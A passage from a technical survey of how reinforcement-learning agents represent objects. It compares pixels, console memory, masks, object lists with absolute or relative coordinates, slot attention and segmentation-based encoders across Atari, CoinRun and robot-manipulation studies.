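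Xie and Alanwar also found that scores on impossible-event tests can be misleading. They trained the predictor for 3,000 steps on synthetic scenes of balls in boxes. Its output then favoured the hidden ball in every scene, and its score on the IntPhys benchmark rose from 84.2% to 93.3%. But similar training without hidden balls in boxes raised the score just as much, to about 94%. Even training in which every object jumped to a random place in each frame raised it to 88.7%. This weakens the earlier V-JEPA result as evidence of permanence, since a model can get better at detecting impossible videos without getting better at tracking hidden objects.

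Cosmos, a video model that predicts each piece of a video from the previous ones, did better with stationary objects. When a box closed over a ball and stayed in place, Cosmos gave evidence of remembering the ball in 97% of scenes after about one second and 87% after two. When the box moved, the figures were 53% and 23%. Cosmos appears to have learned that things stay where they were, but not that a moving box carries its contents along. Some researchers now train models for permanence directly, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues released 1.5 million training samples for this in *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026).

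### Whether prediction is enough

The argument for prediction is that objects explain much of how one frame differs from the next, so keeping track of them should help a network predict frames. The experiment with questions about a room supports this, at least for predicting pixels. The main objection is that a pixel loss weights objects by their size in the image, not by their importance for reward. A 25-pixel coin takes up 0.6% of a 64 × 64 frame, so a network with limited capacity might reduce its loss more by drawing the background accurately than by drawing the coin at all. *TaskSense* (2026) argues more generally that reconstruction encourages a network to keep information whether or not it matters for control.

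In *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) tested agents on a task in which a robot arm has to push an object to a goal, but the object may be hidden. An agent whose world model learned mainly by reconstruction succeeded in 47.8% of episodes. Adding reward and value prediction raised this to 55.6%, and an agent that didn't reconstruct images reached 65.1%. Zhou and Zhang's own method, which also trains the model to separate futures that look alike but have different outcomes, reached 74.6%. But it was the only agent trained on the simulator's true outcomes, including the hidden object's position. The results fit the objection, but they don't show that the weaker models had lost track of the object.

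An agent that plays well also does not necessarily remember objects. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) matched Dreamer's performance on Crafter, a survival game, without reconstructing images. The agent that learned to recognise future frames explored its room well, but the decoder couldn't recover the objects' shapes from its memory. An experimenter could test the objection directly by shrinking the coin while keeping its reward the same, then probing the world model for the coin's position before and after it leaves the frame.

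Dreamer's reward term should help to preserve small objects that earn reward, but like reward itself, it can't separate the coin from an end wall that is always beside it. Reconstruction doesn't fully solve this either, because if the coin and wall always appear in the same arrangement, the network can draw both from a single variable for "end of the level".

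## How the format of the observation changes what is learned

Researchers can change what a network learns by changing the training objective, as a prediction loss does, or by keeping the objective and changing the observation. The same moment of an Atari game can reach the agent as 28,224 grey pixel values, as the 128 bytes of the console's memory, as masks that mark where each kind of object is, or as a list of objects with coordinates. These formats differ in what information they contain, how easily a given network can extract it, and which regularities hold without any learning.

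### Lossless changes of format

Suppose a researcher replaces every observation $o$ with $o' = \phi(o)$, where $\phi$ is lossless, meaning that some function $\phi^{-1}$ recovers $o$ exactly. Every policy $\pi$ for the old format then has a counterpart for the new one:

$$\pi'(a \mid o') = \pi(a \mid \phi^{-1}(o'))$$

The counterpart takes the same actions in the same situations, so the best possible score is the same in both formats. But training may find a different policy, because the network has to undo $\phi$ or do something equivalent, which may be easy or very hard.

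Scrambling the pixels is a simple example. Take a rule that moves each of the 4,096 pixels in a CoinRun frame to a new place, using the same rule for every frame. In a fully connected network, each unit in the first layer has a separate weight for every pixel. If $x$ is the image, $W$ the weights and $P$ the matrix that scrambles the pixels, then

$$(WP^{T})(Px) = Wx$$

because $P^{T}$ undoes $P$. Rearranging the weights therefore cancels the scrambling. The initial weights are independent random numbers, so the rearranged set is as likely a starting point as the original, and the usual optimisers treat all the weights in a layer alike. On average, a fully connected network should learn equally well from scrambled and ordinary images.

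A convolutional network should do much worse. Its small shared filters help only if neighbouring pixels belong together. After scrambling, two pixels that used to touch have only about a 0.2% chance (8 in 4,095) of still touching. A coin becomes a scatter of distant pixels whose pattern changes with the coin's position, so a filter that detects it in one place is useless in another. The fully connected network loses nothing, because even in ordinary images it has to learn what a coin looks like separately for each position.

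### Redrawing a game for people and for an agent

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tried milder changes on both people and an agent. They redrew a platform game but kept its rules and layout. The player has to take a key and then reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy, but nobody told the participants this. A different group of 120 people played each version:

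| Version | What the player sees | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Recognisable objects | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Meaning hidden | Plain coloured blocks for objects and ladders | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Meaning reversed | For example, coins and ice cream in place of the enemy and spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Objects hidden | Dummy blocks all along the platforms, among which the real objects don't stand out | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
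| Platforms and ladders disguised | Similar textures in the empty space | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Similarity hidden | The same disguise, with a different texture for each platform and ladder | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| All object cues hidden | None of the above cues | About 20 minutes | About 40 |

In the original version, nearly everyone took the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 people reached the key first. People had been using the pictures to work out what to do in the game.

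The full game was too hard for the agent, so it played a smaller one. It used a convolutional network and received a bonus for exploring, since the only reward came at the end. It needed about 4 million actions to finish the unaltered version of this smaller game, and hiding the meaning, the objects or the platforms and ladders made no significant difference. To a network that starts with random weights, a picture of a ladder means no more than a coloured block. Only hiding similarity, by making things of the same kind look different, had a clear effect, nearly doubling the number of actions. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to convolution, because a filter that detects one ladder doesn't help with the next if every ladder looks different.

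The agent's results are averages over five successful runs, so they may not reflect differences between versions in how often it failed. The agent also learned each version from scratch, so these results don't conflict with those of trained Atari agents that fail when someone redraws an object. The choice of pictures may hardly matter before training, but training fits the network's filters to those pictures.

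### Console memory and masks

An Atari console's memory is small and contains the positions of the objects, and even things the screen doesn't show, but much of it is hard to use as an observation. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) gives examples such as time counters that are irrelevant to play and single bytes that combine an object's type, orientation and offset. In Kangaroo, several values together give the player's position, and some of them are codes for a height rather than the height itself.

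Suppose a byte stores $32k + x$, where $k$ is an object's type and $x$ is its position from 0 to 31. Type 2 at the far right gives 95, and type 3 at the far left gives 96. A network that receives the byte as a single number has to learn that these neighbouring values mean different objects at opposite edges, while 64 and 95 mean the same object in different places. The byte contains both the type and the position, but the function that recovers them jumps at every multiple of 32.

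Masks keep the layout of the image and add labels. Davidson and Lake (2020), in *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested them on Frostbite, the game that Lake and colleagues had used to argue that DQN lacks knowledge of objects. Their agent was Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. For each of the last four frames, it received eight masks, each marking the pixels that belonged to one kind of object, such as the ice floes or the igloo. The researchers trained ten agents on each type of input:

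| Input | Score after one day of play | Score after seven days of play |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 2,443 | 9,748 |
| Pixels and eight masks | 2,352 | 14,277 |
| Eight masks only | 2,428 | 14,698 |
| Pixels and one mask for all moving objects | 4,426 | 13,169 |

The separate masks raised the later scores by almost half but didn't speed up the first day of learning. A single mask without types helped early on and also provided most of the later gain. Enlarging the pixel agent's network to match the number of weights made no difference. The researchers computed the masks from full-size colour frames, while the pixel agent received small grey ones, so the masks did not just rearrange the same information and may have restored distinctions that the usual processing had blurred.

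The player must complete an igloo to finish a level. On a later level with a dark background, the pixel agents failed to give a high value to a finished igloo, although the igloo looked the same and they had seen this background in training. The agents with masks gave these frames higher values. The igloo's mask is the same on any background, so the format automatically met part of the separation condition.

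Davidson and Lake also blanked out one mask at a time after training. Scores fell sharply without the mask for the player, the land, the floes or the igloo, even in agents that could still see these objects in the pixels. These agents depended on the masks and had not learned to use the pixels instead. The masks gave the locations of objects but not whether they were worth pursuing. Blanking out the fish, which give bonus points, raised the median score of the agents that received only masks, perhaps because chasing fish had distracted them from the igloo.

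### What goes into an object list

OCAtari replaces the image with a list of each object's type, position, size and colour. It can find the objects by their colours and usual places on the screen, or by decoding the console's memory, which is about 50 times faster. Its developers worked out what each byte means by tracking objects on the screen during play, looking for bytes that changed with them, and then altering bytes to see what moved. In their tests on eight games, PPO agents that received only the positions of moving objects over two frames did at least as well as agents trained from pixels.

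An object list can contain both more and less than the picture. The version decoded from memory includes objects that are blinking or hidden behind others. An agent without memory could then respond correctly to a hidden object, but only because the object was still on the list. The program that makes the list would meet the persistence condition, not the agent. JAXtari's lists, by contrast, contain only on-screen objects, as Delfosse and colleagues explain, and leave out internal variables such as the time until an enemy returns.

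The list omits anything that its makers don't count as an object. OCAtari counts small things that the player can interact with, so it treats the walls in Pong and the maze in Ms. Pac-Man as background. An agent can easily learn where Pong's walls are because they never move and have a simple shape. A maze is harder to learn from collisions alone, and OCAtari warns that agents may have trouble with it.

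### Absolute and relative coordinates

Even when a list of objects is perfect, its designer must choose where to measure positions from. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) compared absolute coordinates, measured from a corner of the screen, with coordinates relative to an "anchor" object, usually the player's character. They trained PPO agents on 13 Atari games for 40 million frames, with five random seeds for each game. The lists came from OCAtari's memory decoder and gave each object's type, position and velocity.

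They tried two networks. One was a multilayer perceptron, an ordinary fully connected network that receives the objects in a fixed order. The other was a transformer, which applies the same weights to every object, combines information from different objects through a mechanism called attention, and averages the results. A convolutional network trained on pixels served as a baseline. The researchers put the scores on the scale used for DQN, here with 1 instead of 100 for a human player, and took the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results:

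| Observation | Network | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Convolutional | 0.69 |
| Object list, absolute coordinates | Perceptron | 0.62 |
| Object list, relative coordinates | Perceptron | 0.77 |
| Object list, absolute coordinates | Transformer | 0.54 |
| Object list, relative coordinates | Transformer | 1.10 |

Both networks did worse than the pixel agent when given absolute coordinates, even though the pixel agent's input did not list any objects. Relative coordinates improved both networks' scores and doubled the transformer's.

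The relative coordinates add no information to the absolute ones, since they can be computed by subtracting the player's position from each object's position. But this subtraction is easier for the perceptron than for the transformer. In the perceptron, each object has its own place in the input, so a single unit in the first layer can compute the difference, with a weight of 1 for the object's position and −1 for the player's. The transformer's first layer processes each object separately, so the difference becomes available only after attention has combined the two. This may be why the transformer did worst with absolute coordinates and gained most from relative ones. Derstroff and colleagues put more weight on another explanation: once the relations are explicit, the transformer can process each one separately and then combine them, while the perceptron still has to process all the objects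 at once.

The average also obscures large differences between games. By the published means, the pixel agent did better than the transformer with relative coordinates in eight of the 13 games, including Ms. Pac-Man (3,907 against 2,449) and Kangaroo (6,188 against 3,526), although some of these margins were small. The transformer did better in only four, but by large margins, including 213,542 against 2,800 in Asterix and 7,985 against 1,149 in Gopher. The result is much stronger evidence about the two kinds of coordinates than it is for replacing pixels with lists.

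### Why a shifted scene looks the same

In Asterix, the player moves between platforms and collects objects such as cauldrons. Suppose that the player is at (1, 0) and a cauldron at (1, 5), where the second number is the horizontal position. Later the player is at (3, 4) and a cauldron at (3, 9). The absolute coordinates are all different, but the cauldron's relative position is (0, 5) both times. In general, if an object is at $p$ and the anchor at $a$, moving the whole scene by $s$ gives

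$$(p + s) - (a + s) = p - a$$

Shifting every object by the same amount changes neither their relative positions nor their velocities, so the agent's input stays the same. Its action probabilities and value estimate must then stay the same too, whatever its weights, even before training. What the agent learns from a cauldron in one place therefore applies elsewhere, as long as all the relative positions are the same, which absolute coordinates don't guarantee.

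With relative coordinates, the list no longer includes the player's own position and velocity on the screen, though the agent can still infer them if the list includes something that doesn't move. This loss may matter in Pong, where the transformer scored 13 with relative coordinates and 18 with absolute ones, but the perceptron scored 18 with both.

Derstroff and colleagues tested the trained agents on shifted scenes, on lists in random order and on HackAtari variations. They measured the share of performance that each agent retained:

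$$\varrho = \frac{r_{var} - r_{min}}{r_{org} - r_{min}}$$

Here $r_{var}$ and $r_{org}$ are the returns in the altered and the original game, and $r_{min}$ is the lowest possible return. These are the losses, $1 - \varrho$:

| Agent | Scene shifted | List shuffled | HackAtari variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 88% | Not applicable | 7% |
| Perceptron, absolute coordinates | 44% | 85–93% | 62% |
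| Perceptron, relative coordinates | 5% | 85–93% | 7% |
| Transformer, absolute coordinates | 50% | About 0 | 30% |
| Transformer, relative coordinates | About 1% | About 0 | 4% |

The small losses of the relative agents on shifted scenes must come from chance differences between episodes, because their inputs don't change at all.

The pixel agent's loss is the largest, even though convolution treats every position alike. When the picture shifts, the responses of the convolutional layers shift with it, but the fully connected layers after them have separate weights for each position. The agent therefore recognises the same shapes in positions where it has not learned how to respond to them. CoinRun's centred camera avoids much of this problem, which lends some support to the idea that CoinRun agents needed less varied training than the maze agents because of the camera.

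Shuffling the objects does not affect the transformer because it treats them as a set and averages over them. The perceptron would have learned just as well from any other fixed order, for the same reason as with scrambled pixels. But its weights fit the order it was trained on, so changing the order afterwards ruins its play.

### The choice of anchor

Derstroff and colleagues built a simple game, Tag, to find out how much depends on the anchor. The player chases a target around a square arena with five moving distractors and two fixed landmarks. The objects have headings, so the relative coordinates also rotate with the anchor. The table gives the transformer's catches in 500 steps:

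| Coordinates | Catches |
|---|---|
| Absolute | 1.8 |
| Relative to the player | 22.4 |
| Relative to the target | 20.7 |
| Relative to a landmark | 1.4 |
| Relative to a distractor | 0.7 |

The most informative result is that the agent did no better with coordinates measured from a landmark than with absolute ones. Landmark coordinates don't change when the entire scene shifts, landmark included, so the derivation above applies to them in full. But the landmark never moves within the arena, so these coordinates amount to absolute ones with a different origin. It helps far more to describe the scene from an object that matters to the decision, so that the input directly gives the direction and distance to the target. Invariance to shifts therefore can't be what makes relative coordinates so useful in ordinary play.

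In table football, where the agent controls eleven figures, the researchers chose the ball as the anchor. The transformer with relative coordinates conceded only 73 of 50,000 goals against the same network with absolute coordinates. In every game, a person who knew the game chose the anchor, so the agent didn't have to learn that this object matters.

### Two different results on HackAtari

The pixel agent's loss of only 7% on HackAtari variations seems to contradict the study that introduced them. In the 15 games that Delfosse and colleagues used to compare agents with people, their pixel PPO agent lost more than half its score in 11. Most of the discrepancy comes from the choice of variations. The two studies have four in common, and on these the pixel agents mostly behaved alike:

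| Variation | Delfosse and colleagues, before and after | Derstroff and colleagues, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Amidar, enemies replaced by pigs | 1,052 and 1,313 | 578 and 591 |
| Boxing, starting positions swapped | 99 and 57 | 92 and 91 |
| Frostbite, ice floes lined up | 301 and 9 | 285 and 46 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, a different maze | 7,225 and 326 | 3,907 and 466 |

Both agents' scores collapsed in Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man, and both agents coped with the pigs. Only Boxing gave clearly different results. In other games, the newer study used variations that seem to disturb a pixel agent less. In Kangaroo, removing all the dangers reduced the earlier agent's score from 13,525 to 0, while starting from a random position reduced the newer agent's score only from 6,188 to 6,006. In Breakout, colouring the paddle and ball red cut the earlier agent's score from 391 to 4, while changing gravity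 cut the newer agent's score from 205 to 185.

The method of averaging accounts for more of the gap. The interquartile mean ignores the lowest quarter of the results, which with ten games removes most of the influence of the two collapses. A plain average of the share of its score that the pixel agent kept in each game, calculated from the published means, gives a loss of about 18% instead of 7%. The studies also use different baselines: the earlier one measures scores relative to random play, and the newer one relative to the minimum return. If an agent falls from 1,000 points to 300, random play earns 300 in both versions, and the minimum return is 0, the loss is 100% by the earlier measure and 70% by the newer one.

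The newer agents had also trained for 40 million frames instead of 200 million, and were weaker in several games to begin with. They may have had less time to specialise, but no experiment has tested whether the shorter training made them more robust.

### What a list leaves for reward to teach

An agent that receives a list of objects doesn't have to learn to detect them. The list also meets part of the separation condition, because an object keeps its type label whatever it looks like and whatever is beside it. But the label is an arbitrary code, so the agent is in much the same position as Dubey and colleagues' players when they saw plain coloured blocks. It can tell where things are and which ones are alike, but it can learn which to seek and which to avoid only from reward.

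Whether reward teaches an agent which objects matter depends on how the objects vary in training. In Tag, the targets and distractors differ only in type, but they move independently, so an agent that chases the wrong type gets little reward. The transformer with the player as anchor learned to tell them apart well enough to catch about 22 targets with 0 to 10 distractors, although it had trained only with five. In Pong, the SCoBot relied on the opponent's paddle even though the objects were labelled.

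Derstroff and colleagues' results for Pong with an invisible opponent only partly fit this. With absolute coordinates, hiding the opponent lowered the transformer's score from 18 to −20 and the perceptron's from 18 to −19, much like the SCoBot's drop in the earlier experiments. It didn't affect either network when the coordinates were relative. The invariance doesn't explain why, because the list gives the opponent's height relative to the agent's paddle as directly as it gives the ball's.

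The pixel agent wasn't affected either. It scored 17 with and without a visible opponent, whereas the pixel agents in the earlier experiments dropped to about the level of random play when the opponent was hidden. Reward in ordinary Pong hardly determines how much an agent relies on the opponent, so this could vary between training runs. But hiding the opponent doesn't seem to have hurt any of the five newer agents, which suggests that the results differ because of how the agents were trained or how the researchers hid the opponent.

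Hiding the opponent may also change a list in ways unrelated to the ball, for instance by emptying an entry that was always filled in training. The version of Pong in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving would avoid this. If the agents with relative coordinates still returned the ball, they would have learned to follow it rather than the opponent, and the choice of coordinates would have influenced which object they relied on.

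## Building objects in: slots, segmentation and pretrained vision

An agent can receive a list of the objects in Pong only because someone wrote a program that finds the ball and the paddles. Most images come without such a program, so researchers have designed networks that divide an image into objects without labels. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the most common method, slot attention, which turns an image into a small set of vectors called slots, each meant to represent one object. Other researchers take the objects from a segmentation model already trained to outline things in other images, or start from a large network pretrained on pictures and text. In nearly all of this work, the agent relies on something other than reward to learn where the objects are.

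### How slots divide an image

A convolutional network first turns the image into $N$ feature vectors $x_i$, each describing one region and its position. The $K$ slots $s_j$ start as random vectors. Three learned linear maps, $k$, $q$ and $v$, bring features and slots to a common size $D$, and the network scores every region against every slot:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{k(x_i) \cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{M_{il}}}$$

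The second formula is a softmax over the slots, so each region's shares $A_{ij}$ add up to 1 and the slots compete for it. Suppose a region showing part of a saw scores 2 with one slot and 0 with the only other slot. The first slot gets 88% of the region and the second gets 12%. If the first score rises to 4, the second slot's share falls to about 2%. Ordinary attention applies the softmax over the regions instead, so both slots could concentrate on the saw and neither on the coin.

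Each slot then takes a weighted average of the regions it has won:

$$u_j = \sum_i \frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_l A_{lj}}\, v(x_i)$$

A small recurrent network computes the slot's new value from its old value and $u_j$, and the competition repeats with the new slots. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds in training. After the first round, some slots still covered parts of several objects, but after the second, each covered a single object.

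All slots share the same weights and differ only in their random starting values. No slot is therefore reserved for coins or for the left side of the picture, and the network can use more slots in testing than in training. But a coin may occupy the second slot in one frame and the fifth in the next unless something links the frames.

Nothing in these steps requires a slot to hold an object. That depends on training, in which a decoder draws a picture $\hat{o}_j$ and a mask $m_j$ from each slot separately, then combines them into one image. The masks add up to 1 at every pixel, and the loss is the squared difference from the real image:

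$$L = \Big\lVert o - \sum_j m_j \odot \hat{o}_j \Big\rVert^2$$

Each slot can hold only a limited amount of information, and the decoder renders each slot separately. Keeping all of a red cube in one slot is therefore efficient, because the network has to store the cube's colour and shape only once.

In computer-drawn scenes with up to six objects, the masks scored 98.8% for agreement with the true outlines, where 0 is chance and 100% is a perfect match. They scored 98.5% on a grey version of the same scenes, so colour is not always necessary. But on a different set of flat shapes, the score fell from 91.3% in colour to 69.4% when every shape was white on black. In one of five runs on a third dataset, the network cut the images into stripes, so training a network to reconstruct images doesn't guarantee that it will separate them into objects, even in simple scenes. Locatello and colleagues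 expected difficulties with complicated backgrounds and textures. Five years later, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, still described slot methods as too sensitive to low-level features and limited in their ability to capture contours and shapes.

A slot trained on still images holds a region that is easy to draw as a unit, which is not quite what Spelke meant by an object. A coin painted onto the background of a CoinRun level would probably get the same kind of slot as a coin the agent can collect.

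### Why reconstruction can favour the wrong objects

Like a world model's pixel loss, the reconstruction loss for slots doesn't depend on reward. Suppose a network has one slot left for either a coin or a hill in the background. Without the slot, the coin's 25 pixels each have a squared error of 0.5, which adds 12.5 to the loss. The hill's error without the slot is only 0.02 per pixel, but it covers 1,000 pixels, so it adds 20. Giving the slot to the hill therefore reduces the loss more, although the hill never affects the score. Extra slots would solve the problem here, but a crowded scene can have more hills than slots.

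*DINOSAUR*, as *QASA* (2026) describes it, reconstructs a pretrained vision network's features for an image rather than the image's pixels, which makes slot attention work better on real photographs. These features may give less weight to shading, but a small object still contributes little to the loss because it occupies few regions.

Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, instead give the static background a separate vector that is the same for every frame, so the slots only have to represent what differs between frames. In their tests on two tasks, this modestly improved results. A fixed background vector would help with a hill that never moves, but not with a large cloud drifting across the sky.

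### What slots give a policy

Until 2023, researchers mostly judged slots by how well they outlined objects. Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether they also help an agent earn reward. They trained several kinds of encoder on images of randomly placed shapes, then trained PPO agents on top for 2 million steps. The best slot encoder was SLATE, which uses slot attention with a more powerful decoder. In each task, the agent is a red circle among other shapes:

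| Task | How to earn the reward | Success with SLATE slots | Success of a convolutional network trained only by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object Goal | Reach the blue square without touching anything else | 98.5% | Over 80% |
| Object Interaction | Push the blue square into a corner | 78.7% | About 80% |
| Object Comparison | Reach the only object that has no duplicate | 97.9% | Below about 50% |
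| Property Comparison | Reach the only object with its colour or its shape | 98.0% | Below about 50% |

Slots made the largest difference where the agent had to compare every object with every other. Agents whose encoder divided the image into a fixed grid of regions failed these tasks, even though they combined the regions with the same kind of transformer. The parts therefore have to correspond roughly to objects. The transformer matters too, since success fell to about 24% on Object Comparison and 3% on Object Interaction when Yoon and colleagues replaced it with a fully connected network, which depends on the order of the slots.

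They also trained a network using only reward, with several separate encoders meant to represent different objects. It succeeded in about half of the comparison episodes. The researchers suggest that a reward at the end of an episode is too weak a signal for discovering objects, while reconstruction provides a training signal from every image. The results fit this explanation, but the encoders also differed in design from slot attention, so the training signal may not be the only cause.

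Slots carry an object's appearance, whereas a hand-supplied list may contain only a code for its type. When the comparison tasks included new colours, an agent given the true list fell from almost 100% to 30% or less, because the new objects had code numbers it had never seen. Agents with slots also got worse but usually did better than the agent with the list, presumably because a new colour still resembles the old ones.

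The target in Object Goal is always a blue square, and Yoon and colleagues recoloured only the objects to avoid. These tests therefore don't show whether an agent looks for anything blue or for any square, the same ambiguity as with the yellow line in the maze. A slot can contain both colour and shape, and reward doesn't indicate which one defines the target.

How well slots outline objects is an unreliable guide to how useful they are for control. In a 3D task in which a robot finger must touch one object before any other, SLATE sometimes split objects between slots and captured the finger badly. The agent that used these slots still learned faster and succeeded more often than agents with a convolutional network or a single-vector code.

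### World models made of objects

A world model can also predict each object's next state separately, instead of the whole scene's. Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) built one called DLPWM and compared it with DreamerV3 in *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*. DLPWM describes a scene as a set of particles, each with its own position, depth, size, transparency and appearance. The researchers trained both models to lift objects with a simulated robot arm, using seven combinations of shape and colour, and tested them on two new combinations.

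DLPWM modelled images well. Its reconstructions of the new combinations had a perceptual error of 0.064, compared with 0.096 for DreamerV3, and the two models tied at 0.118 when predicting 15 steps ahead. DLPWM did worse as a basis for a policy, which Ferraro and colleagues tested only on the standard task of lifting a cube. The arm learned to reach the cube within about 100,000 steps but had trouble grasping and lifting it.

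To find out why learning was unstable, Ferraro and colleagues examined the frames around 39 contacts between arm and object. The position, size and appearance values of a cube's particle should change when the arm pushes the cube, but they already shifted during the ten frames before contact, when the arm was merely close. The policy would then receive input in which the cube moves or changes size just as the gripper closes on it. The paper's abstract and introduction present this shift as a main cause of the unstable learning, but the analysis and conclusion offer it only as a hypothesis, and the evidence comes from two random seeds. An experimenter could test the hypothesis by holding the cube's values fixed until contact and checking whether the grasp improves. Ferraro and colleagues propose a gentler version as future work, smoothing each object's values with a running average.

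ObjectZero learned to lift a block in the same simulator, so contact can't be an obstacle for every object-based model. Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, built it from a frozen slot encoder, a graph network that predicts how the slots affect each other, and a search through possible future actions. The encoder had learned from images of random play, and it starts every frame with the slots from the previous one to keep each object in the same slot.

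ObjectZero did slightly better than DreamerV3 at lifting and clearly better than several agents that use slots without a world model. But it only equalled EfficientZeroV2, which searches in the same way and represents the image as a whole. EfficientZeroV2 is the fairest comparison because ObjectZero is based on its code and uses nearly all of its settings. ObjectZero's lead over DreamerV3 may come from the search rather than from representing objects separately. Vakhitov and colleagues didn't test the agents with altered objects or layouts, which might have revealed a difference.

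Nishimoto and Matsubara's agent, STICA, learns its slots while it plays. In eight first-person tasks with targets and obstacles, it averaged 12.38 points against 10.20 for DreamerV3. Most of that lead came where the agent had to press the right button among several. In the simplest task, reaching a target with few objects around, DreamerV3 scored higher, with 19.13 points to STICA's 13.63.

The gain came mostly from how the policy uses the slots. With STICA's other features removed, its object-based world model did marginally better than a similar model of the whole scene. Adding transformers that let the actor and critic process the slots separately gave a noticeable gain, and adding causal attention gave a substantial one. In causal attention, a small network gives each slot a relevance score between 0 and 1, and STICA multiplies the attention that the actor or critic pays to the slot by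 this score. Suppose the actor would give 40% of its attention to each of two slots and 20% to its own token, and the slots' scores are 0.9 and 0.1. After the weights are rescaled to total 100%, the first slot gets 60% and the second about 7%.

Nishimoto and Matsubara acknowledge that they use "causal" loosely, defining it as dependency between tokens. If a coin always stood next to a wall, both slots could get high scores. In their button tasks, the target changes whenever the agent presses it, so attending to a fixed place doesn't work, and the critic's attention maps highlight the current target. Like other importance maps, these are evidence of what the network depends on, but not proof.

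STICA also beat DreamerV3 on Yoon and colleagues' tasks, for instance by 33.3% to 15.6% on Object Interaction, but its score there was far below the 78.7% that PPO reached with pretrained SLATE slots. The agents' training differed in several ways, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that learning slots and a policy together is much harder than starting with good slots.

Some newer models also separate the features of each object that change from those that stay constant. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds slots on pretrained vision features, then penalises the network if its representation of features that should stay constant, such as colour, varies over time. The penalty trains the network to treat a cube in successive frames as the same cube, which reconstructing single images doesn't do.

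### Slots compared with whole-image features

Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025), in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, compared slots with two networks that describe the whole image. One was DINO, a general vision network, and the other was R3M, which learned from videos for use in robotics. The slots came from SAVi, a version of slot attention for video. The policies learned by imitating 2,000 demonstrations per task, not from reward, so the experiment concerns what an encoder makes available. These are the shares of successful attempts:

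| Task and test condition | SAVi slots | R3M | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a red cube to a target | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Same, other objects in new colours | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Same, new background colours | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Same, other objects in new sizes | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Pick up the cube and hold it at a set place | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Put the cube in a bin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Slots have their clearest advantage with the new colours. A purple block that the robot should ignore changes R3M's description of the entire image, but with slots, most of the change stays in the block's own slot. Chapin and colleagues conclude that slots are consistently more robust, but their figures support this less well for the other changes. With objects in new sizes, SAVi lost 0.13 and R3M lost 0.12, and R3M remained ahead.

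SAVi had the advantage of training on images from these tasks, which DINO and R3M had not, but the disadvantage of having about 25 times fewer parameters. In the pick-up task, the agent using R3M usually grasped the cube and then let go in the wrong place, so the result doesn't show that R3M failed to detect the cube.

In the bin task, the robot with slots carried the cube above the bin but did not release it. The researchers suspect that the cube already appeared to be inside the bin from the single front camera. If so, the slots represented both objects, but the policy couldn't tell whether the cube was above the bin or inside it, because the image didn't contain enough information about depth.

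### Objects from a segmentation model

*SegDAC* (Brown and Berseth, 2025) uses pretrained networks to find objects, so the agent doesn't have to learn to discover them. The agent controls a simulated robot and learns from reward with SAC, an actor-critic method. A person supplies a few words, such as "robot", "cube" and "background". For each frame, a pretrained detector draws boxes around the things that match these words, and a pretrained segmentation model outlines whatever is in each box. The program then averages the vision features inside each outline into one vector, or token, and adds the box's position. A transformer chooses the action from these tokens. The vision models stay frozen, so training with reward changes only the transformer.

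The number of tokens SegDAC uses depends on how many things it finds, and can vary from 5 to 21 within an episode. The researchers argue that this design avoids two weaknesses of slots, which are fixed in number and rely on reconstruction. Limiting SegDAC to five tokens hurt performance only slightly in a simple pushing task but considerably in harder tasks.

Brown and Berseth trained agents on eight tasks for a million steps each without visual changes, then tested them with altered camera, lighting, colours and textures. SegDAC's overall return beat earlier methods' by 15% on easy changes, 66% on medium ones and 88% on hard ones. These are relative gains, so 88% could mean a rise from 0.16 to 0.30 on a scale that ends at 1. The hard changes are designed to confuse the agents, for example by giving the table the same colour as the cube.

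Results varied widely between tasks. With the hard table colours, SegDAC scored 0.60 at pushing a cube, while the closest rival, SAM-G, scored 0.40. At picking up a cube, SegDAC scored only 0.11, a 68% drop from its ordinary return. It came first in six of the eight tasks with new table colours and in all eight when the object to be handled had a misleading texture. SegDAC therefore meets the condition of separating objects from their correlates better than the alternatives do, but some changes of appearance still greatly reduce its performance.

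SegDAC's detector learned what cubes look like from other images, its segmentation model learned where things end in the same way, and a person chose the words given to the detector. The agent used reward to learn which of the resulting tokens to act on, not to discover the objects. This is much like giving the agent a list of objects by hand, except that SegDAC's list comes from ordinary images and can contain mistakes.

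The gains could come from dividing the scene into objects or just from good pretrained features. To test this, Brown and Berseth averaged the features into a single vector for the whole image, which made performance worse in seven of eight tasks. This is good evidence for keeping the objects apart, but the change also replaced the transformer with a simpler network, and Yoon and colleagues' results show that this alone can greatly affect performance. A cleaner test would keep the transformer and give it a grid of image regions from the same pretrained encoder.

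SegDAC has no memory, so it can't meet the persistence condition. It often completes its task even when the segmentation model misses an important object for a few frames, but that object is usually still in the image. The features of neighbouring regions contain some information about it, because the pretrained encoder mixes information from the whole image before SegDAC divides it into tokens.

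### Robots that follow instructions

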